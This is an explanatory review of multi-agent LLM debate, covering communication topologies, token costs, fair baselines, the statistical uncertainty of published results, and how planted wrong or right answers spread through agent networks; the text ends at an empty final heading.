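# Communication topology and group size in multi-agent LLM debate

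## How a multi-agent debate is connected and what it costs

In multi-agent debate, several instances of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer the same question. Each instance, called an agent, first answers alone, then reads answers from other agents and revises its own. The agents then vote on the final answer. They may be copies of one model or different models. The method needs no retraining and no access to a model's internal workings, and research on it has grown quickly. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) counted 141 studies, including 14 from 2023 and 70 from 2025, although their search ended in July 2025.

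A debate's designer chooses how many agents take part, how many times they revise their answers, and which agents read which others. The last of these is the debate's topology. Of the 151 debate designs that Motger and colleagues found in those studies, 72.2% let every agent read every other, largely by convention. The topology affects the price of a debate because providers charge by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word. It also affects how one agent's mistake spreads to the rest, and how easily an overseer, a person or model outside the debate, can later trace where an answer came from.

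### The procedure

Du, Li and colleagues described the original version of multi-agent LLM debate in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2024), first posted in May 2023. Every agent tries to answer the question, unlike in the debate that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, where opponents argue before a human judge.

Each agent first solves the problem independently. Because models generate text with some randomness, even copies of the same model often produce different solutions. The experimenter then pastes the other agents' solutions into each agent's next prompt and asks for a revised answer. This step is called an update, and the experimenter can repeat it using the newest answers each time. If the agents still disagree at the end, the group's answer is the most common one.

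Du and colleagues illustrate debate with two agents solving a school math problem. A treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies, and the agents must find the total number of gems. One agent immediately gives the correct answer, 595. The other sets up its equation wrongly and answers 225. After reading its peer's solution, it corrects the number of rubies but keeps a mistaken count of emeralds and answers 560. It reaches 595 at the second update. Agents usually exchange worked solutions rather than just final answers, which gives each agent more text to process.

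Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) write the same procedure in compact notation in *Debate or Vote*. Let n be the number of agents and y(i, 0) the first answer of agent i. At update t, agent i receives the question again, along with the answer y(j, t−1) of every agent j that it can read, and uses these to produce y(i, t). After T updates, the group's answer is the most common one among y(1, T), y(2, T), ..., y(n, T).

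In this form, called simultaneous debate, all the agents revise at once, each working from the answers of the previous step. Motger and colleagues found it in 47.0% of designs. Another 42.4% are sequential, meaning that agents speak in turn and later speakers read what earlier ones have just written. Order matters in sequential debate because an early answer can anchor all the later ones. The counts below assume simultaneous updates unless marked as sequential.

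Papers also define a "round" differently, so debates with the same number of rounds can differ in length. Choi and colleagues count only the updates. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, count the independent answers as round 1. Their short debate, which stops at round 3, therefore has two updates, and their full 14-round debate has 13.

### Who reads whom

A topology is easiest to picture as a graph, with a dot for each agent and a line between two agents that read each other. The degree of an agent is the number of lines that meet at its dot. Li, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology*, measure how full the graph is by its density, the number of connections present divided by the number possible. Among n agents there are n(n−1)/2 possible pairs, so with E connections the density is

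D = 2E / (n(n−1)).

In a fully connected debate, each agent reads all the others, so the density D is 1. In a ring, each agent reads only its two neighbours, so there are as many connections as agents (E = n) and D = 2/(n−1), or 2/5 for six agents. When every agent has the same degree, as in both of these, D is that degree divided by n−1.

A chain is a ring with one connection removed, so the two end agents have one neighbour each. In hub-and-spoke, which many papers call a star or a centralised system, one agent exchanges messages with all the others, who do not read each other's messages. In a tree, one agent at the top connects to a few below it, each of those connects to a few more, and the connections never form a loop. Chains, hubs and trees all join n agents with n−1 connections, the fewest that can connect the whole group, so their density is 2/n.

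The table shows these for six agents. Its tree has one agent at the top, two in the middle, and three at the bottom, with two of those three under one parent and one under the other. The last column gives the most updates any agent's first answer could need to influence every other agent, assuming it crosses one connection per update.

| Arrangement of six agents | Connections | Density | Degree | Messages read per update | Updates to reach everyone |
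|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 15 | 1 | 5 | 30 | 1 |
| Ring | 6 | 2/5 | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| Chain | 5 | 1/3 | 1 at the ends, 2 elsewhere | 10 | up to 5 |
| Hub-and-spoke | 5 | 1/3 | 5 for the hub, 1 for the rest | 10 | up to 2 |
| Tree | 5 | 1/3 | 1 to 3 | 10 | up to 4 |

The bottom three rows have the same density and the same traffic, yet an answer may need two updates to reach every agent through a hub and five to reach the end of a chain. Density therefore predicts traffic fairly well but is a poor guide to how information moves. The number of updates also limits how far answers spread. In a ring of six agents with two updates, each agent's final answer can draw on every first answer except that of the agent opposite.

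Degree matters most when the agents are unequal. Li and colleagues consider six agents, one of which runs a stronger model. If the strong agent has degree 5, all the others read its output at the first update. If it has degree 1, only the central agent reads its output at the first update, and the others get its ideas through the central agent at the second.

The same topology name can refer to different patterns of connection. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) treats a topology as a directed graph, in which an arrow shows whose output another agent can see, and arrows need not run both ways. Motger and colleagues define the ring as one-way, with each agent passing its answer only to the next, so agents read half as many messages as in a two-way ring. The chain varies even more. In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026),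 agents answer one after another, and each sees all earlier answers, not just its predecessor's. Six agents then read 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 messages, or 15 in total, in a single pass.

### Counting what the agents read

At each update, the two agents on a two-way connection read each other's messages, so E connections result in 2E messages read. This equals D × n(n−1), where n is the number of agents and D is the fraction of possible connections that are present. The separate formulas follow from this count.

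- Fully connected: each of the n agents reads the other n−1, which gives n(n−1).
- Ring: each of the n agents reads two neighbours, which gives 2n.
- Hub-and-spoke: the hub reads n−1 answers and each of the other n−1 agents reads the hub's, which gives 2(n−1).

Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, derive the first of these in the same way. They also show that a debate in which a leader consults k peers needs at most 2k readings per round, which equals the hub-and-spoke figure when the leader consults every peer.

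With six agents, two updates and answers of 200 tokens, fully connected agents read 30 messages per update and 60 in total, or 12,000 tokens of one another's text. In a ring they read 24 messages in total, or 4,800 tokens, and with a hub they read 20, or 4,000 tokens. The gap widens as the group grows, because the number of messages rises roughly with the square of the number of agents when they are fully connected, but roughly in proportion to it in a ring or around a hub. Twelve agents read 132 messages per update when fully connected, 24 in a ring and 22 around a hub. Sparse debates can still match the accuracy of dense ones.

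Peers' text accounts for only some of the tokens a debate uses. The debate prompt that Li and colleagues use repeats the original question each time, and every agent has to write its answers whatever it has read. Suppose the question takes 100 tokens. The six agents produce 18 answers, six at the start and six at each of the two updates, so they read the question 18 times (1,800 tokens) and write 3,600 tokens. The fully connected debate then uses 17,400 tokens, the ring 10,200 and the hub 9,400. Compared with the fully connected debate, the ring cuts the peers' text by 60% but total tokens by only 41%. The percentage saved is even smaller when the question is long or includes an image.

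Several design choices change these figures. If agents keep the full transcript instead of only the latest answers, the second update of the fully connected debate involves 60 messages instead of 30, and the total rises from 60 to 90. If each agent also rereads its own last answer, as in the formulation of Choi and colleagues, each update involves n more messages. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires more computation than ordinary prompting, and they also tried condensing the other agents' answers into one summary. Each agent then reads one short text, but a model must first read all of those answers to write it.

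Reading takes up room as well as money. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, consider an agent with a fixed window of W tokens that has to hold both what it reads and what it writes. If the question takes q tokens, each peer message m and fixed instructions c, a fully connected agent has

g = W − q − (n−1)m − c

tokens left for its own reasoning. With a window of 2,000 tokens, the question and answers above, and c set to zero for simplicity, each of six fully connected agents keeps 900 tokens to think in. An agent in a ring, which reads two messages and not five, keeps 1,500, and one that reads nobody keeps 1,900. In hub-and-spoke the burden is lopsided: the hub keeps 900 and everyone else 1,700. Where windows are generous this hardly matters, but where they are tight an agent may run out of room before it reaches an answer.

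Published figures for token use and communication are hard to compare because authors count different things. Li and colleagues count only input tokens, while Wang and colleagues count both input and output tokens. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives the communication overhead of an all-to-all debate as the number of rounds times the number of agents, which amounts to counting each answer once, however many agents read it. For six agents and two updates, this gives 12, although the agents read 60 messages. Counted this way, a ring and a fully connected debate would appear to have the same overhead.

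### What a debate has to beat

A group of agents that never communicate can still do better than one agent if they vote on the answer. When a model makes different mistakes on different attempts, the right answer recurs more often than any single wrong one, so a vote selects it. A debate outscoring a single agent therefore doesn't prove that communication helped, because the final vote alone might account for the improvement.

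The natural control is a majority vote on the independent first answers, which is a debate with T = 0 in the notation of Choi and colleagues. Every debate begins by producing those answers, so the comparison isolates the effect of the exchange. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* uses the same control, comparing a group with no communication against four connected arrangements while keeping the agents, the randomness of their sampling, the maximum answer length and the final vote the same.

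The other standard baseline is self-consistency, which *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) describes as sampling several lines of reasoning from a model and taking the majority answer. When a debate's n agents are identical copies with identical prompts, a vote on their first answers is the same as self-consistency with n samples. The two baselines differ when the debate mixes different models or when self-consistency uses more samples than the debate has agents.

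A fair comparison gives majority voting as many samples as the debate generates. A debate with six agents and two updates generates 18 answers, so a vote on the first six uses only a third of them. If the debate wins, the extra computation may be the reason, and spending it on more independent samples might have helped as much or more. Kim and colleagues object that existing evaluations compare architectures under different prompts, tools or computational budgets, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the architecture. Matching computation matters in practice because voting alone has proved competitive with debate.

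Studies fix the total budget in different ways. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) matches the number of answers by comparing three agents debating for three rounds with a vote on nine independent samples. Kim and colleagues cap the total number of reasoning steps, so each member of a team gets fewer than an agent working alone. Nguyen and colleagues give every agent the same context window, and whatever an agent reads uses up part of it.

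Matching the number of answers is the simplest of these, but it still favours the debate, because a revised answer uses more tokens than an independent one when the peers' text is counted. In the running example, an independent sample uses 300 tokens, 100 to read the question and 200 to answer it. The six-agent debate should be compared with a vote on 18 samples if we match the number of answers. If we match tokens instead, counting reading and writing equally, the ring should be compared with a vote on 34 samples and the fully connected debate with a vote on 58.

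## Six agents at four levels of connection

Li and colleagues ran the first systematic test of how the density of connections affects a debate, posting it in June 2024 and publishing the final version that November. The models they used are now old, and one of their benchmarks, a set of grade-school word problems called GSM8K, has become easy. Their ring of six GPT-3.5 agents scored 84.5% on it, and in 2026 Wang and colleagues measured 98% for a ring of eight GPT-5.6 Luna agents. The study still matters because later work on sparse debate builds on it. In their survey, Motger and colleagues credit it with showing that fewer connections can maintain or even improve performance at a much lower cost. The evidence is much stronger for the lower cost than for the improvement.

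### The design

Every main experiment used six agents running the same model. Within each topology, every agent was connected to the same number of others. The four topologies gave each agent 5, 4, 3 or 2 connections, for densities of 1 (fully connected), 4/5, 3/5 and 2/5 (the ring). Each debate lasted five rounds. The agents answered independently in the first round and updated their answers in the next four, before a final majority vote. A side experiment mixed models of different strength and got better results with the stronger one at the centre.

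Li and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for the text problems and GPT-4o for MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images. They drew 100 questions at random for each experiment with a GPT model and 500 for each experiment with Mistral 7B, a small open model they used only for labelling because it did poorly at arithmetic.

For the task they call MATH, they cite *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), which introduced a dataset of 12,500 high-school competition problems across seven subjects. However, they used only a sub-task named "algebra linear 1d composed", and that name fits a different collection. *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models* (2019) describes a module called "linear_1d" that generates equations in one unknown, such as 2(x−10) + 3 = 17x + 10. In composed versions, the solver first has to work out some of the equation's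 terms from other definitions. The scores below are therefore probably for machine-generated linear equations, so comparing them with published results on competition mathematics could be misleading.

In the labelling tasks, an agent reads two dialogues with an AI assistant and picks the more helpful one in one task and the more harmless one in the other. Li and colleagues shuffled the order of the two dialogues because a model may favour whichever comes first. The score is the share of cases in which the group agrees with human annotators. Developers can use such labels to train other models, so better labels could improve that training.

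They also took two steps to reduce random noise. The more important was to generate one set of first answers and reuse it for every topology, because they had noticed that most of the variation between runs came from those answers. Differences between topologies could then come only from the updates. The second step was to lower the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0.25 for the text arithmetic problems.

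### What the ring saves

The table gives the scores from the ten six-agent experiments that used fixed connections. The "vote" column gives the score for a majority vote on six independent answers. All scores are percentages except in the chess row, where the score measures the quality of the chosen move.

| Task and model | Vote | Density 1 | 4/5 | 3/5 | 2/5 (ring) | Input tokens saved by ring |
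|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH sub-task, GPT-3.5 | 60.0 | 64.0 | 67.5 | 63.0 | 66.0 | 41.5% |
| GSM8K, GPT-3.5 | 80.0 | 84.5 | 83.5 | 86.5 | 84.5 | 43.6% |
| Arithmetic, GPT-3.5 | 84.0 | 90.0 | 88.7 | 88.0 | 90.7 | 34.5% |
| Chess moves, GPT-3.5 | 53.4 | 56.5 | 56.6 | 55.5 | 56.6 | 32.0% |
| MathVista, GPT-4o | 53.0 | 58.2 | 57.8 | 55.4 | 59.4 | 33.1% |
| MathVista, GPT-4o, temperature 0.25 | not given | 57.8 | 57.4 | 57.4 | 59.0 | 37.6% |
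| Helpfulness, GPT-3.5 | 57.0 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 57.0 | 59.0 | 50.0% |
| Helpfulness, Mistral 7B | 62.6 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 64.6 | 66.6 | 53.5% |
| Harmlessness, GPT-3.5 | 67.0 | 67.5 | 67.0 | 67.5 | 68.5 | 53.3% |
| Harmlessness, Mistral 7B | 60.0 | 60.7 | 62.2 | 60.4 | 61.7 | 52.2% |

The ring cuts the number of answers agents read by 60%, but it cuts input tokens by less because each agent still reads its instructions and the question.

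A simple formula connects the two figures. Let f be the share of a fully connected debate's input tokens that consists of other agents' answers. Lowering the density to D removes a fraction 1 − D of those answers, so

saving = f × (1 − D).

On the MATH sub-task, the savings were 14.6%, 29.2% and 41.5% at densities 4/5, 3/5 and 2/5, almost proportional to the number of connections removed. Dividing the savings by the fraction of connections removed (0.2, 0.4 and 0.6) gives values of 0.73, 0.73 and 0.69 for f, the share of the input made up of peers' answers.

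The same calculation gives an f of only about 0.5 for MathVista at the default temperature. GPT-4o uses at least 225 tokens, and often several hundred, for each image, whatever the topology. Without the image tokens, the ring's saving on MathVista rises from 33.1% to 40.6%. In the labelling tasks, f is between 0.8 and 0.9, possibly because the debate prompt that Li and colleagues print for labelling doesn't repeat the two dialogues. These figures exclude output tokens, so the saving in total cost is smaller.

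A test with four agents on GSM8K fits the same pattern. Agents connected in a ring, each reading two peers instead of three, used 25.6% fewer input tokens than fully connected agents and scored 82.7%, compared with 81.7%.

### Accuracy does not follow density

Scores don't rise steadily in any row of the table as the connections become sparser. On the MATH sub-task, accuracy rises by 3.5 points at density 4/5, drops below the fully connected score at 3/5, and recovers in the ring. On GSM8K the best density is 3/5, which is the worst or joint worst in most other rows.

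The ring beats full connection in nine of the ten experiments and ties in the other, with an average lead of about 0.9 points. If the two were equally good and the experiments were independent, the ring would have a 1 in 512 chance of winning all nine untied experiments. But the experiments aren't independent, because several share a model and two use the same benchmark at different temperatures.

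Density 3/5 scores below full connection almost as consistently as the ring scores above it. It does worse in eight experiments, ties in one and does better in one, with an average deficit of about 0.8 points. The ring's wins are therefore not proof that sparse communication improves answers, since removing 60% of the connections seems to help but removing 40% seems to hurt. Li and colleagues do not explain the dip, and it may be chance.

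One of their side experiments suggests that chance plays a large part in the differences between densities. They repeated the GSM8K test with random connections, so that each agent saw each peer's answer with a probability equal to the density. The scores were 84.5% at density 4/5, 83.5% at 3/5 and 84.0% at 2/5. Density 3/5 was the worst of the three in this test, although it had been the best with fixed connections.

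### How large a gap 100 questions can show

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool. The standard error of an accuracy s measured on n questions is then √(s(1−s)/n). For an accuracy of 64% on 100 questions, the standard error is 4.8 points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 9 points either way. The largest gain in the table, on the MATH sub-task, is 3.5 points.

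That comparison is too harsh on Li and colleagues, because both topologies answered the same questions from the same first answers. A question that all six agents get right at the start will probably come out right under either topology, and it adds nothing to the difference between them. In Miller's formula for paired scores, the standard error of a difference is

√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂),

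where SE₁ and SE₂ are the two separate standard errors and r is the correlation between the scores question by question. With no correlation, the gain of 3.5 points would carry a margin of 13 points either way. With a correlation of 0.9, which is high, the margin shrinks to about 4.2. The shared first answers help a great deal, but the gain still falls inside the margin.

These margins use a normal approximation, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that such intervals are unreliable on small benchmarks. Counting the questions on which two topologies differ avoids that problem. If one topology correctly answered four questions that the other missed, and the other had no such advantage, chance alone would produce a split that uneven, in either direction, one time in eight between equally good topologies that disagreed on four questions. If every disagreement favored the same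 topology, six would be needed to pass the usual 5% test.

The published error bars are much tighter than this. For Mistral 7B on harmlessness, Li and colleagues report 60.7 ± 0.3 for full connection and 62.2 ± 0.2 at density 4/5. The gap is large relative to those error bars, but it amounts to only seven or eight questions out of 500, and the standard error from sampling 500 questions is about 2.2 points for each score. They don't explain what the ± measures in these tables. Many of the scores on 100 questions aren't whole numbers, as they would be after a single pass, so they must be averages over repeated runs or over rounds.

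Wang (2025) explains in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that repeated runs on the same questions show how much a model's answers vary, but not how much the result depends on which questions the experimenter happened to draw. Wang gives the example of two models that answer 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly. Even if each model always repeats its answers, the number correct has a standard deviation of about five from one sample of questions to the next. Wang also finds that variation in the models' answers is usually the larger source of noise in paired comparisons, so averaging over runs may have made the comparisons by Li and colleagues more precise than the single-run calculation above suggests. A reader can't tell how much more precise without the number of runs or the results for each question.

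Lowering the temperature is a more doubtful remedy. Miller advises against it unless the low temperature is itself the object of study, because it changes the model's behaviour and can make scores vary more between questions even as they vary less between runs. In a debate, it may also make the agents' first answers more alike, leaving them less to discuss. On MathVista, however, Li and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy between temperatures of 1 and 0.25.

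Other researchers have used larger samples. *Stay Focused* (2025), which studies debates that drift from the original problem, used several hundred examples per dataset to get a margin of error of 5 points. Most of the differences in the table would be too small to detect even with that margin.

The topologies are especially hard to tell apart on labelling, where guessing would get 50% and GPT-3.5 reaches only 57% to 59% on helpfulness in all four. Choi and colleagues later ran fully connected and sparse debates on similar labels with two other small models and got between 47% and 54%. Li and colleagues' fairest comparison between debate and voting is also on labelling. Their six agents each give an initial answer and four updates, 30 answers in total, so they compared debate with a vote on 30 independent GPT-3.5 answers. The vote scored 56% on helpfulness and 66% on harmlessness, slightly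 below the 58.5% and 67.5% of full debate. On the other tasks they compared debate only with a vote on six answers, so debate's lead there could come from extra computation.

### Why reading fewer answers might help

Li and colleagues offer two explanations for how a sparse debate could match or beat a dense one. One is that extra answers can mislead. They took three GSM8K questions and gave a single agent between two and five reference answers, the numbers that agents read at the four densities. They varied the proportion of correct references from none to all in steps of a quarter, and estimated from 100 runs how often the agent then answered correctly. (A quarter of two answers isn't a whole number, so some of these proportions can hold only approximately or on average.)

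Adding more references made the agent more likely to be right when most of them were correct, and much more likely to be wrong when most were wrong. This is what we'd expect from an agent that leans towards the majority of what it reads. If each peer is right 70% of the time, an agent that always copies the majority will be right 78% of the time after reading three peers and 84% after reading five. If each peer is right only 30% of the time, the agent's accuracy falls from 22% with three peers to 16% with five.

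The effect is plausible, but sparse communication helps a group only on questions that most agents get wrong, and does some harm on questions that most get right. On GSM8K the vote on first answers was correct for 80 of 100 questions, so the second kind was far more common. If this effect alone decided the outcome, full connection should have beaten the ring there, but the two tied. Three questions are enough to show that the effect exists, but not to show its net result over a whole benchmark.

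The other explanation is that sparser groups take longer to settle on an answer. Once all the agents give the same answer, they almost never change it, so any further updates have little effect. Li and colleagues counted the rounds before each group became unanimous, and sparser groups needed more of them in both the reasoning and the labelling tasks. They infer that sparse groups avoid settling too early and explore more possible solutions.

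Agreement is almost bound to be slower in a ring, where a first answer needs three updates to reach the agent on the far side. Li and colleagues didn't separately test whether the extra time improves the answers, for instance by stopping the sparse debates when the dense ones reach agreement. Later results give some reason to doubt that it does. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* found that average accuracy in ten mixed teams of small models rose from 84.6% to 87.2% with the first update, then stayed flat through three more. Wang and colleagues had each of eight agents read two randomly chosen peers, and accuracy was close to its peak after one update. Neither experiment measured how long the groups took to agree, but if longer discussion were the main benefit of sparse debate, we'd expect accuracy to keep rising after the first update.

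Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rigorously explain why sparse connections could improve performance and have no method for finding the best topology, but their evidence on cost doesn't depend on either. Input tokens fell in every experiment and at every reduced density, by about as much as expected from the number of messages removed, and the ring never scored below full connection. Any one of the ten tests could have missed a loss of a few points, but a large loss would probably have shown up in at least one. These results are a good reason to choose a ring over full connection when money is short. The evidence that a ring gives better answers is much weaker, because its average lead was less than one point.

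## How wrong and right answers spread as connections are added

A connection passes on whatever an agent has written, right or wrong. Total scores, like those Li and colleagues compared at four densities, combine the harm from spreading mistakes with the benefit from spreading corrections. *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured the two effects separately by planting answers.

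### Planting one wrong or right answer

Their groups had six GPT-3.5 agents, each with its own role and prompt, answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. For each topology, they collected 500 questions that the group answered correctly and 500 that it got wrong. On the questions the group had got right, they made one agent give a wrong answer and checked whether the group's final answer became wrong. On the others, they gave one agent the correct answer and checked whether the final answer became correct.

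Their measure scores each agent i as F(i) = 1 if planting an answer there flips the group's result, and 0 if it doesn't. The score for a topology with N agents is

(1/N) × the sum over all agents of F(i)/√d(i),

where d(i) is the agent's degree. Dividing by √d gives less weight to well-connected agents, which would be expected to have more influence.

Shen and colleagues started with every agent connected to every other and removed connections at random until only a chain was left. Planted errors and planted right answers both spread most under full connection. The score for errors was up to 19% lower in the chain, and the score for right answers was 10.5% higher under full connection than in the chain. Accuracy on ordinary questions was highest at moderate densities, which they explain as a balance between spreading right answers and limiting the spread of errors.

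The weighting makes the effect of topology look smaller than it is. In a fully connected group of six, every agent has degree 5, so the score can't exceed 0.45 even if every planted answer flips the group. In a chain, it can reach 0.80. If flips are equally common wherever the answer is planted, the chain's 19% lower score means it had 55% fewer flips from right to wrong. By the same calculation, full connection had about twice as many flips from wrong to right.

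The 19% and 10.5% figures are relative changes from different starting points, so they don't show that errors spread more easily than corrections. The net effect in ordinary use also depends on how often a lone agent is wrong in a group that would otherwise be right, and how often the reverse happens. Shen and colleagues created those situations and did not count how often they arise.

Their debates are also sequential. Connections run one way and never form a loop, so even in a "fully connected" group, each agent reads only what earlier agents said. Because the researchers collected the questions separately for each topology, the chain and the dense group may have answered different questions.

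The evidence that accuracy peaks at moderate density is weaker than the evidence on how answers spread. With GPT-4o, a random graph scored 84.3% on MMLU, a chain 83.0% and a fully connected group 82.4%, but the test had only 153 questions, so the groups got 129, 127 and 126 right. In a larger test, with GPT-3.5 on 1,000 MMLU questions, the chain beat the fully connected group by 1.5 points with five agents and by 2.4 points with both seven and nine.

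The gap was much wider on GSM8K math problems, where a chain of GPT-4o agents scored 88.3% and a fully connected group scored 80.1%. Yet Du and colleagues' debate method, in which every agent also reads every other, scored 91.4% in the same comparison. The two fully connected designs differed by 11 points, more than the chain differed from either, so the roles, speaking order and method of reaching a final answer probably mattered at least as much as the density of connections.

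Shen and colleagues used their findings to build EIB-Learner, a program that designs a topology for each question. It feeds the question and the agents' role descriptions to two small neural networks. One passes information along a chain, to model the suppression of errors, and the other passes it through a fully connected graph, to model the spread of right answers. Each network scores every possible connection between two agents. Another component weights the two sets of scores based on the question, and the program then picks connections at random, using the blended scores as probabilities. Training uses 40 or 60 questions and rewards topologies that lead to correct answers.

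EIB-Learner averaged 91.4% over six benchmarks with GPT-4o, compared with 90.0% for G-Designer, the best competing method for learning a topology. On MMLU it led by three questions. Removing the network meant to suppress errors lowered EIB-Learner's average accuracy on three benchmarks from 91.1% to 89.3%. Removing the one meant to spread right answers lowered it to 87.5%, about twice as large a drop.

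The chain resisted planted errors best in the earlier experiment, but another test casts doubt on the idea that chains are safe. When Shen and colleagues gave one agent a malicious prompt, simple topologies such as chains and trees lost up to 11.8% in accuracy, while EIB-Learner lost 1.24%. A possible reason is that each agent in a chain depends on a single predecessor, so the damage may vary greatly with the position of the bad agent.

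### When a false claim multiplies

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, study the same question with a mathematical model borrowed from epidemiology, which follows one false claim through a network. Each agent either has not met the claim, has received it but not repeated it, is repeating it as true, or has rejected it and still holds the correction. Only agents that are repeating the claim pass it on. An agent can reject the claim on receipt, but if it later loses the correction, it can pick the claim up again.

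When all agents are alike and every connection carries the same exposure, the claim's early growth depends on a single number,

R = q × τ × λ.

- q is the chance that an agent reached by the claim goes on to repeat it. It combines the chance that the agent doesn't already hold a correction with the chance that it adopts the claim before rejecting it.
- τ (tau) is the amount of exposure that a repeating agent gives each neighbour before a correction stops it.
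- λ (lambda) is the largest eigenvalue of the graph, a measure of how fast things multiply along its connections. Give every agent the number 1, then repeatedly replace each agent's number with the sum of its neighbours' numbers. In the long run, the total grows by an average factor of λ per step.

If R is below 1, each agent repeating the claim leads, on average, fewer than one other agent to repeat it, and the claim tends to die out. If R is above 1, the claim tends to spread at first. When every agent has the same degree, λ equals that degree, so it is 2 for a ring and 5 for six fully connected agents. In the other six-agent arrangements introduced earlier, λ is 1.80 for the chain, 1.90 for the tree and 2.24 for hub-and-spoke. Hub-and-spoke therefore has a higher λ than the ring, despite having one fewer connection.

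Taken alone, this is a reason to use as few connections as possible. But Niu and colleagues also require that each agent hear enough opinions to correct its own mistakes. They assume that each agent takes one majority vote over its own answer and its neighbours' answers, and that these answers are independent and equally likely to be right.

Their example has 32 agents, each right 65% of the time, and a target of 90% accuracy for every agent after this vote. With 15 opinions an agent reaches 88.7%, and with 17 it reaches 90.1%. A sixteenth opinion doesn't help, because an even number of votes can tie. Each agent therefore needs at least 16 neighbours, since its own opinion is one of the 17.

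The largest eigenvalue of a graph is never below its average degree, so in any network that meets the target, R is at least q × τ × 16. Niu and colleagues set τ at 0.12, which makes this 1.92q. A network can be both accurate and safe only if q is below about 0.52. They work through three values:

- If q is 1/6, even full connection gives an R of only 0.62, so every graph is safe and accuracy alone decides the choice.
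- If q is 1/3, λ must stay below 25, so agents with equal degrees can have between 16 and 24 neighbours.
- If q is 2/3, 16 neighbours already give an R of 1.28, and no graph meets both requirements.

The theoretical result for q = 1/3 corresponds to the moderate density that Shen and colleagues found best. But the width of the safe range depends heavily on τ, the average number of times a repeating agent exposes each neighbour before a correction stops it, and 0.12 is low for a debate. In an ordinary debate, every neighbour reads the agent's answer at the next update, so τ would be about 1 or more. Sixteen neighbours would then be safe only if fewer than one reader in 16 repeated the false claims it read.

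An ordinary debate can also reach the target more easily, because its final vote pools every agent's answer. If the 32 first answers were independent, a vote on them without any communication would be right about 96% of the time. The conflict between accuracy and safety therefore matters most when there is no final vote and each agent must act on its own conclusion.

Niu and colleagues also simulated 21,000 spreading claims on 32-agent networks, counting an outbreak when at least seven agents repeated the claim. With q at 1/3, outbreaks rose from 4.6% of runs at 16 neighbours, where R is 0.64, to 19.6% at 30 neighbours, where R is 1.20. With q at 2/3, they rose from 26.6% to 58.4%. Some claims spread widely when R is below 1 and many die out when it is above 1, so R = 1 is not a sharp boundary in a network of this size.

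### When extra readers dilute the message

All of this assumes that a new connection adds exposure without weakening the existing ones. Niu and colleagues prove a different result for agents whose total influence is fixed. If each sender has a total exposure b to divide among its readers, then

R = q × b

for every topology in which each agent has at least one reader. With k readers, each connection carries b/k, so adding readers makes each one proportionally less likely to pick up the claim. Density then has no effect on whether a new error starts to multiply. It can still affect how far the error eventually gets. In the simulations with a fixed total and q at 2/3, outbreaks ranged from 15.8% to 28.2% of runs depending on the degree, although R was 1.2 throughout.

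In a real debate, senders don't have a fixed amount of influence to divide among readers, because the fifth reader gets the same full text as the first. Dilution is more likely on the reader's side, since an agent that reads five answers may give each of them less weight than an agent that reads two. If all agents have the same number of connections and each divides a fixed amount of attention among its peers, R again doesn't depend on density.

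A designer could also fix the total number of exposures per update by sending each answer to two readers and choosing new readers each time. Over a long debate, every agent might hear from every other, but each update would involve no more exposures than in a ring.

### The experiment with grok-4.3

To test the theory on a real model, Niu and colleagues ran six instances of grok-4.3 on 36 invented tasks, each with two possible answers. They connected the agents in a ring, in a graph where each agent had four neighbours, or all to one another. Each agent had a private source with a stated reliability between 0.74 and 0.90. One agent started with a false answer, and its neighbours saw that answer labelled as 0.80 reliable. Each of the other agents decided whether to adopt the false answer only once, when it first reached them, and only agents that adopted it passed it on.

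| Topology | Degree | Direct adoptions from the first agent | Share of exposed neighbours adopting | Share of the other five agents that ever adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 0.667 | 1/3 | 0.200 |
| Four neighbours each | 4 | 1.333 | 1/3 | 0.333 |
| Fully connected | 5 | 1.667 | 1/3 | 0.333 |

The last column comes from 12 of the tasks, in which they let the claim spread until it stopped. Going from two neighbours to four increased the claim's final reach in four of those tasks and left it unchanged in the other eight. Going from four to five did not change it in any of them.

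The direct adoptions are exactly one third of the degree because of how the experiment was designed. In all 420 decisions, grok-4.3 followed the stated reliabilities. It adopted the false report when its own source was rated 0.74 or 0.78, said it was unsure at 0.80, and kept its own answer at 0.82 and above. Two of the six agents had sources rated below 0.80, and Niu and colleagues rotated the ratings evenly among the agents, so the average share of adopters had to be one third if the model followed the ratings. They acknowledge this, and describe the experiment as a controlled test of following instructions, not an estimate of how readily models believe false claims on their own.

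The plateau has a similar cause. Only the two agents with weak sources could come to believe the claim, and four neighbours per agent were already enough for it to reach both. In the ring, an agent with a strong source could keep the claim from reaching an agent that would have believed it.

The experiment also leaves out the spread of right answers. Agents that kept the right answer did not pass it on, so a neighbour of the first agent saw one false report whether it had two neighbours or five. In a fully connected debate, that neighbour would also have read four other agents, most of them probably right. The experiment confirms that a false report is adopted by more agents when more agents read it, if each reader reacts in the same way, but it can't show whether they do.

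### Copies of a model share their mistakes

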